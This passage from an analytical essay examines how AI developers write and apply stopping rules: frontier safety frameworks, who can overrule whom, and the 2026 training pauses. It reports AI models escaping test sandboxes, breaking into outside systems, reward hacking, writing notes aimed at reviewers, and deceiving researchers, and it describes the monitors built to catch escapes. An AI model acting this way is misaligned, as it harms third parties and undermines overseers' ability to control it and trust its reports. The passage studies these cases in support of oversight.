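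Axon did not explain its analysis when The Markup asked, and the figure counts cases where police could have used a drone, whether or not it would have worked. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who had worked with the board, wanted independent tests of whether Axon's products make people safer. A small pilot might have supplied some of that evidence. This is a good reason to let reviewers approve projects with conditions, as Microsoft's can, instead of only approving or rejecting them. The Axon board's list of controls for a pilot could have served as the conditions.

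A veto may also encourage teams to avoid review. They could describe a risky product as a minor update, or stop telling the reviewers about their doubts. But companies also bypass reviewers who have no veto, as Smith did with the school drones. Triggering reviews without relying on the team's own description of its project would reduce the problem. So would a release system that blocks any product the reviewers haven't approved.

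Schuett and colleagues add that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to do it for them, and that a powerful board would itself need oversight. These are reasons to limit a veto, but not to leave the decision to the product team.

A limited veto, like the one at the third hiring-tool company, would answer most of these objections. Reviewers there could pause a product, but the chief executive could overrule them in writing, so they could not hold up a useful product forever.

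Even this would not have prevented every failure described here. Smith could still have overridden Axon's board the same afternoon, but he would have had to give the directors his reasons. If the GPT-4o testers had been able to pause the update, they might not have done so, because they thought only that it felt slightly off, and nobody had told them how much flattery was too much.

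## How do AI developers write stopping rules in advance?

The GPT-4o testers had no rule for how serious a doubt had to be to stop a launch. The leading AI developers have tried to write such rules in advance for a few far more dangerous capabilities. They do this in frontier safety frameworks, which are written policies that link dangerous capabilities in a developer's most advanced models to required safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have since built on these frameworks.

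A company starts with a harm it fears, such as an amateur making a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, which describes how capable a model would have to be to make that harm much more likely. Staff then test new models against the threshold. If a model is below it, work continues as usual. If a model reaches it, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it holds back the release, or in some cases the training, until they are ready.

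Staff can agree on a threshold more easily before anyone has tested the model. They don't yet know whose launch the rule will delay, so they can debate the standard without pressure from a vice-president who wants to launch.

The frameworks cover very little of what ethics principles cover. OpenAI's deals with "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An unfair hiring tool would fall far below that threshold, and no threshold covered GPT-4o's flattery of users. OpenAI narrowed the scope further in April 2025, when it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It reasoned that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules could deal with it.

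### One threshold, from test to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

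OpenAI begins with automated tests. It uses a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker might find a way past the refusals, and gives it the best available tools. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since people may later learn to get more out of the same model.

Each test has a score, chosen beforehand, that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The 80% rule for the hiring tool worked automatically, but here the score only informs the group's judgement. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, for example by outside experts.

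If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards worked in tests, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development. OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

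OpenAI had to apply this threshold in August 2026. After tests of Astra, a model still in development, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not "rule out" a Critical level. OpenAI acted before it had proof, as a cautious trigger should require. It tightened its security requirements and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical.

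The wording leaves room for a partial halt, because the full halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies a standard that it writes itself. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work. OpenAI had set the trigger for a halt in advance, but it had to work out much of the condition for resuming after the trigger had been met.

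### What would make each company stop?

OpenAI's rule is one of the clearer ones because it separates release from development. Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, made a similar distinction. Meta would not release a model that significantly helped someone towards a catastrophic attack, and would stop developing one that "uniquely" enabled such an attack, unless it could reduce the risk. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same thing, Meta's model would not be unique, and the rule to stop development would not apply.

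The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework is mostly about release. A model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before Google offers it to the public. For some capabilities, Google also wants a safety case before large-scale use inside the company. The framework recommends security levels for models in development but does not clearly oblige Google to stop training.

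Microsoft makes the broadest promise. Its *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists three capabilities that the company tracks: offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Microsoft finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, it will "pause development and deployment" until its methods can do so. The clause makes no exception for when a competitor carries on, but Microsoft decides when it has reduced a risk sufficiently.

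In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic promises a delay only under certain competitive conditions. Companies revise these texts often, so the table gives the date of each. Anthropic issued five versions of this policy between February and July 2026.

| Developer and date | What triggers a halt | Work it covers | Who decides | If a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
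| Anthropic, July 2026 | No strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for a "highly capable" model, while Anthropic leads; weaker protection than rivals if all of them are careful | Development and release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The promise to delay generally lapses |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | Release at High; development too at Critical | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on three conditions |
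| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case | Mainly release | A review forum, for model releases | In 2025 Google wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on other developers |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | A risk it can't sufficiently reduce | Development and release | Senior executives | No exception in the pause clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | Significant help towards a catastrophe, or uniquely enabling one | Release; development too in the worse case | Senior decision-makers | The model may no longer count as unique |

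OpenAI sets fairly strict conditions for relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival. It must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it publicly admits what it is doing, and if it stays more protective than the other developer. The last condition offers less protection than it seems to, because OpenAI could give up most of its safeguards and still be more protective than a rival with almost none.

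All five rules depend on words such as "sufficient", "adequate" or "strong". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 text, criticized OpenAI for not specifying how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is the same problem as that of the two managers and the word "fair", but at a later stage. The frameworks define the danger much more precisely than the ethics principles do, but they are nearly as vague about what would make it acceptable.

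### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI and Anthropic?

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, which the company's leadership may approve or reject, so an executive can release a model against the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, confirmed that the committee can order safeguards, including a halt to a release.

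However, the committee depends on staff to tell it about problems in time. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Employees also have a limited check, since they can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation.

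At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" about whether to go ahead. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. They must promptly share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

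The trust has more power if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk on the world but wants to continue anyway. If a major reason for continuing is that its own models add little to the danger rivals already pose, both the board and the trust must approve the decision. This gives a body outside management a veto when the company is most tempted to excuse itself. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk assessments, and it must approve the reviewers.

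The trust cannot protect its own veto in the same way, because the board must approve changes to the policy but only has to consult the trust about them.

Anthropic also shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so many colleagues would know about an alarming result that an executive wanted to ignore. The company has promised not to retaliate against staff who report a breach, and staff can take reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member.

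### The promise Anthropic gave up

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI traces this promise to the policy's first version, in which Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. Stopping was the default, but an exception to the promise let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

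On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that has two lists of safeguards. The first contains measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, such as maintaining its existing protections against people who want help with biological weapons. The second contains measures the whole industry ought to take, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

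Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if using AI to do AI research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is as good as theirs.

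The first of these promises ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which is also when a delay would start to hurt the company most.

Anthropic argues in its defence that the danger to the world depends on all developers, not just one. If it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the companies that had stopped would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, similarly told TIME in February 2026 that halting the company's own training would not have helped anyone while competitors continued. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

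The old thresholds were also getting harder to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. A company in that position has to decide on weak evidence whether to stop.

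Unlike the old policy, the new one requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, explain why it thinks the benefits justify them, and say when it considers a risk high in absolute terms. The new policy also adds a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but calls them "not hard commitments". Outsiders will probably learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than before, though that reasoning is less likely to lead to a halt.

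Chris Painter of METR, the testing organisation, told TIME he worried that without fixed thresholds that force a decision, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. GovAI raised the possibility that other companies would weaken their own frameworks in response.

### When does stopping alone help?

Anthropic's argument is easier to judge with numbers, so the table below uses invented ones. Suppose two developers are each about to train a model for which safeguards aren't ready. The careful one would add 4 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by going ahead, and its rival would add 10. For simplicity, the table adds the two risks together.

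| What happens (all figures invented) | Risk from the careful developer | Risk from the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go ahead | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| The careful developer stops and the rival carries on as before | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The careful developer stops and the rival becomes more reckless | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| The careful developer stops and the rival partly follows | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Both halt until safeguards are ready, then resume | 1 | 2 | 3 |

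If the rival takes no notice, stopping alone still helps, because there is one dangerous model instead of two. Stopping does harm only if it makes the rival more dangerous by more than the 4 points that the careful developer would have added. This could happen if the rival had been copying the careful developer's safety research, or if the careful developer had been advising governments on their rules.

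The break-even point depends on how much risk the careful developer adds. If its model added 12 points instead of 4, the total would be 22 if both developers went ahead, and stopping would be better even if the rival became more reckless and reached 16. So Anthropic's argument gets weaker as its own models get more dangerous. The argument is strongest for a company that adds little risk and has a lot of influence, and companies are likely to see themselves that way.

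A large lead also helps. If the rival needs another year to build its model, the careful developer can spend six months on safeguards and still release first. This lowers its own risk from 4 to perhaps 1 without giving up any influence. The promise that Anthropic kept for when it is in the lead fits this case well.

There is little evidence about which row of the table is closest to the truth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offers some on both sides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies take up a responsible practice once they see that it attracts good recruits. If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, they might copy a halt too. But a halt is a much bigger sacrifice than most of the practices that attract recruits, so a rival could admire it without stopping its own training.

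The commercial cost of a short delay may be smaller than companies fear. In late November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next model on its own. Johnson (2026) put the delay at six weeks in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose. Investors might react differently to an open-ended halt to training, which is a much bigger step than a six-week delay.

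### What would a verified joint halt change?

A joint halt is the best outcome in the invented table, but two sensible companies might still not agree to one, because each would gain more by going ahead while the other halts. Suppose, again with invented scores, that each company gets 2 if both go ahead and 3 if both halt. If only one halts, it gets 1 and the other gets 4.

Each company then does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. Going ahead brings 4 instead of 3 if the other halts, and 2 instead of 1 if the other also goes ahead. Both therefore go ahead and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 from halting together. A joint promise to halt doesn't solve this, since each can still get 4 by secretly breaking it.

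Inspections can make keeping the agreement worth more than breaking it. If each company can quickly detect the other's training runs, a company that cheats gains very little before the other resumes training and both end up at 2. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3 and breaking it about 2. Detection has to be quick because a company that trained in secret for six months might still get most of the benefit of going ahead alone.

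According to *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*, an AFP report in Asharq Al-Awsat, Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI, under rules that companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, could check. It admitted that this would be harder than nuclear arms control because training is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". By November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asking for legal limits on speed instead, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

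### A rule that its author can rewrite

Even someone who accepts Anthropic's argument about rivals can object to how the promise ended. A stopping rule matters only when the company that wrote it would rather continue, so if the company can change the rule at that point, the rule adds little to what its executives would have decided without it. Donig made the same objection when Google deleted its limit on weapons.

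Anthropic had adjusted its rules close to a deadline before. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that a few employees capable of stealing the model added little to that danger. This reasoning may well be right, but Anthropic was judging a change to its own rules just before a launch.

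Anthropic does, however, appear to have taken its policy seriously. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several breaches, including a round of tests that it had finished three days late. It could identify that delay only because the rule set a limit of three months. The new version of the policy extended the limit to six months. No one can measure a breach of the current requirement for a "strong argument" so precisely.

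Anthropic can reply that it made the change openly and gave reasons, and that breaking a promise in a crisis would have been worse than withdrawing it beforehand. Since April 2026, it has also made clear that it can pause whenever it thinks it should, but any company can do that without a written policy. The earlier promise was worth more because it limited Anthropic's discretion. Anthropic could have kept part of that value by requiring the trust's consent, or several months' notice, before it weakened the rule again.

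## When have AI developers actually stopped, and what made them?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, but it still held back models or stopped some of its training several times before the end of the year. OpenAI, whose rule for halting development was still in force, did the same. Each halt covered only part of a company's work, and most ended within weeks.

Several of them involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. The tasks are set in "environments", simulated workplaces with a way of scoring the result. A model sometimes learns to get the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

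The table lists the main decisions that the two companies have disclosed, including one that turns out not to be much of a halt.

| Decision (2026) | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | What continued | Length and resumption condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April | The model's skill in cybersecurity | Unclear | Release to the public | Defensive use by selected companies | Open-ended; a later model went to the public with new safeguards |
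| OpenAI, training pause, July and August | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | No individual named | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Other training, then smaller runs under stricter controls | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August for new security requirements |
| OpenAI, Astra, from 7 August | Tests that could not rule out a Critical level | No individual named | Astra work below a new security standard | Astra work that met the standard | Until each piece of work met the standard |
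| Anthropic, training pause, August | Unauthorised access during cybersecurity tests | No individual named | Some tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Other training | Several weeks for most of it; some still waiting for review or better monitoring on 31 August |
| Anthropic, Model 2, August | None given | Unclear | Nothing that Anthropic had planned | Heavy use inside the company | No plan to release |
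| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Failed internal safety tests | Unclear | An October launch | Sales of other GPT-6 models | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed by November |
| Anthropic, new releases, disclosed 30 November | Misuse detection below its standard | Unclear; Amodei announced it | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Until detection improves; no date |
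| Anthropic, next model, 30 November | A wish for a higher standard of safety | Unclear; Amodei announced it | The start of training | Security and alignment work | At least six weeks; longer if progress is too slow |

The table leaves out a case from June, when Anthropic shut off two models for all customers in response to a White House directive (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026).

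### A restricted model and a month-long freeze

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills. It did not intend to offer the model to the public, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, and gave it only to selected companies. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) called this programme, Project Glasswing, an "urgent attempt" to use the model for defence. A model that can find security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so early access gives defenders time to fix the flaws.

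Since February, Anthropic's written policy had committed the company to a delay only in two narrow competitive situations, so Anthropic probably made this decision outside the policy. It later released Fable 5, a related model, to everyone, with filters that blocked answers in certain high-risk areas. The decision therefore only delayed public access to a model of this kind.

Anthropic had also interrupted its own work twice by then, though outsiders learned the details only at the end of August, from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and restarted from an earlier version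 of the model.

The second, longer interruption came in April, when Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because staff were producing them faster than anyone could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as cheating or broken tasks. Repaired environments had to pass a new review before returning to training.

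Anthropic has some evidence that this was worth a month. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test area and attacked other systems to get a better score. None of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly in the same simulations. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of ordinary training, since all 80 environments were faulty, compared with about a tenth of the normal mix. Even with the checks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed an automated warning as a false alarm, which left a faulty environment in use.

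Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The transfers began in April and most of the teams had finished by early summer, although reports in September mentioned the transfers alongside the incidents of July. The security team directed the work, which took priority over research where necessary, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work. Few of the ethics staff in the earlier interviews could have hoped to interrupt product development on that scale. It probably helped that Anthropic itself was under threat, because its models had become worth stealing.

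### Why did OpenAI pause training in the summer?

In its first halt, immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release.

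OpenAI began restricting Astra on 7 August over a separate concern, that the model might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

The break-in led to the two-week pause, while a written threshold led to the restrictions on Astra. OpenAI's 18 August post announcing the pause opened with both the break-in and the Astra finding, but on 1 September OpenAI dated the pause to the aftermath of the break-in, in which Astra had played no part. Both the break-in and the threshold probably delayed the largest planned training run, which was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

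OpenAI began a gradual release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its doubts. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get the model first so they could fix their own vulnerabilities. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

To justify the release, OpenAI published new test results. In one test, it gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in, along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the older model.

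These are large improvements, but OpenAI had not yet published its standard for a Critical model, so we can't tell whether a score of 80% would also have been good enough. A test modelled on the last accident may also miss accidents of a different kind.

One of OpenAI's new rules applies to individual training runs. Before the break-in, its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Automated monitors now check for signs such as unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards, and alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

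This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas for the intern who spoke to Ali and colleagues, it fell on whoever wanted to stop. The rule also lets the people who receive the alert decide. They are much more likely to use this power than a power to cancel a whole model, because a mistaken pause only delays one run.

### What did Anthropic stop in August?

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The testers had deliberately removed the models' usual cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake had left the models with internet access. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute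 reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody at Anthropic knew about it for about seven months, so nobody could have stopped anything in response during that time.

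After the July discoveries, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on those models for several weeks. In the meantime, it built software that detects a model trying to escape its test area, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Outside testing resumed under new conditions. Anthropic asked each partner to cut the model off from the internet by default, confirm the cutoff before every test, tell the model plainly what it must not do, and monitor it continuously. Most of the paused training had restarted by 31 August, when Anthropic disclosed the pause. Some environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand, and others until better detection software was available.

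"Model 2" is a weaker example. In a risk report that August, Anthropic described it as an unreleased model with a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, and had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release and that Model 2 was one of them (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*), so keeping it unreleased is weak evidence of a safety decision.

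Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, which can help build later models. Keeping it from customers therefore did little to slow the company's research. Anthropic also admitted that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, so a threshold based on those tests would not stop even a stronger model.

### Was GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled or replaced?

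OpenAI planned an October launch for GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that would be much better at working without human help, but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. The company told CTV News that "it didn't quite meet the bar" (Ha, 2026, *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model occasionally misled users about its activities or acted without approval (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues*).

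A test result prompted this halt, but it is less clear which rule OpenAI applied. Its Preparedness Framework has no threshold for dishonesty. But the decision fits the launch rule OpenAI adopted after the trouble with GPT-4o, under which deception can block a release.

In *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, Hale (2026) expected only a delay, while other reports described a cancellation. The difference was small for customers, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, to its GPT-6 safety documentation. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

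A stopping rule should lead to a repaired product where one is possible, so a quick replacement isn't necessarily a bad sign. An outsider judging this case would want to compare the two models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

### What did Anthropic announce on 30 November?

Amodei's essay of 30 November described three different decisions, which some news reports treated as one. The first was to pause the general release of new frontier models. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently" done this until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. The passage gives no date for resuming releases. Eadicicco (2026) led with this decision in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

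Anthropic had also restricted its employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This closes part of the gap that Model 2 exposed, because it limits what a model can do inside the company as well as who can buy it.

The third decision was to delay pretraining, the first main stage of training, for a model that did not yet exist. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The six weeks in the headlines refer to this delay. Johnson applied the figure to the release of the latest model, but Gangwar, Nolan and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, all connect it with training.

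The two decisions had different triggers. Anthropic paused releases after finding that its classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. No specific incident prompted the training delay. Ortutay quotes Amodei as saying that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic may extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress. It has not tied that decision to a published score, so the length of the delay will depend largely on what its leaders find satisfactory.

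By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. In the same essay, Amodei asked lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

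### Thresholds, tests, incidents or pressure?

Only the restrictions on Astra clearly followed from a threshold that a company had published beforehand, more than a year earlier. Test results also ended GPT-6.1 and delayed Anthropic's releases, but those models had failed internal standards.

The two training pauses of the summer followed incidents, which exposes a weakness in rules based on capability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches the Critical level, and Astra was the first model to reach it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were therefore below that level, so the framework would not have restricted their development. They could still do real-world harm, though far less than the severe harm the framework is meant to prevent. Anthropic's incidents likewise came from ordinary mistakes in setting up a test as well as from what the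 models were willing to do.

The effect of outside pressure is harder to assess. The summer's incidents prompted an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry thought the letter had caused the training pauses. But OpenAI had already begun restricting its models immediately after the break-in. The incidents are enough to explain why the pauses began, though the letter may have influenced how long they lasted or how openly the companies discussed them.

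Pressure is a more plausible cause of the November training delay, which was not prompted by an incident or threshold. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Congress was also about to get a new Democratic majority, whose House leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority. Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step towards the laws proposed in the essay. He may have been sincere, but the pressure may still have affected the timing.

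The public accounts are least informative about who made the decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly write "we" in their statements. Their policies give senior leaders the final say, but the statements on the summer halts don't record what the reviewers recommended, or whether anyone asked for a longer pause and was overruled. A halt that a chief executive wanted is much better evidence about that chief executive than about whether the Safety Advisory Group or a worried engineer could have stopped the same work against the chief executive's wishes.

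We also know only about the halts that companies chose to disclose. Anthropic didn't publicly disclose its February interruption for about six months, and either company may have had others like it. Staff may also have asked for halts that didn't happen, which a company has less reason to publicise.

### Were the halts mostly good publicity?

One reason for scepticism is how little the companies stopped. OpenAI's main training pause lasted two weeks, and Anthropic resumed most of its paused training within about a month. Both companies continued other work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that "neither is stopping." Gizmodo accused both of "paying lip service" to global guardrails while continuing their own development.

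Both companies also had reason to look responsible. They were reportedly preparing stock market flotations worth a trillion dollars or more, and Nolan thought they seemed to be competing to appear more attentive to safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A slower race is less of a risk for the leader than for the companies behind it. When Anthropic announced its training delay in November, its shares opened about 7% higher.

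The companies reply that the halts were expensive. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to follow its mission. Both statements come from people who want credit for the halts, and neither gives the cost of a particular one.

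Some of what OpenAI gave up is visible anyway. The two-week pause equals a quarter to a half of the four to eight weeks it had planned between the September launch of GPT-6 Astra and another major model in October. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring needs computing power equal to about 20% of what it uses to run the models it monitors, and that need will continue long after the publicity has faded. It also dropped GPT-6.1, a nearly finished product, when Semafor was describing OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative from Anthropic.

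The timing of Anthropic's August disclosure also suggests it wasn't a publicity stunt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company was insisting its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. By then it had probably already paused some of its higher-risk training. If Anthropic had mainly wanted praise for the pause, it would have announced it straight away instead of letting OpenAI take the credit. But its silence meant that the public heard the company's reassurances without knowing about the pause.

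The desire for good publicity therefore explains some of the announcements better than it explains the halts themselves. In most cases, staff had found a definite fault, and the company stopped the affected work until it had a fix. That is an improvement on the 2025 launch of GPT-4o, which went ahead despite testers' doubts. Such halts are also the easiest to accept, because the company can see how they will end. No halt in 2026 has yet required a company to keep a valuable model off the market for a year, or to let a rival overtake it while it searched for a safeguard that might not exist.

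Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were "a good first step" but that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI and Anthropic brought in outside reviewers, including METR, to examine what had gone wrong, but each company decided for itself when to restart training. Anthropic had mostly restarted its training before METR finished reviewing the company's incidents.

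## Can outsiders make a company keep to its stopping rule?

An outsider who wants to hold a company to its stopping rule needs at least one of three powers: to get information the company would prefer to keep private, to penalize it for breaking the rule, or to order work to stop without its consent.

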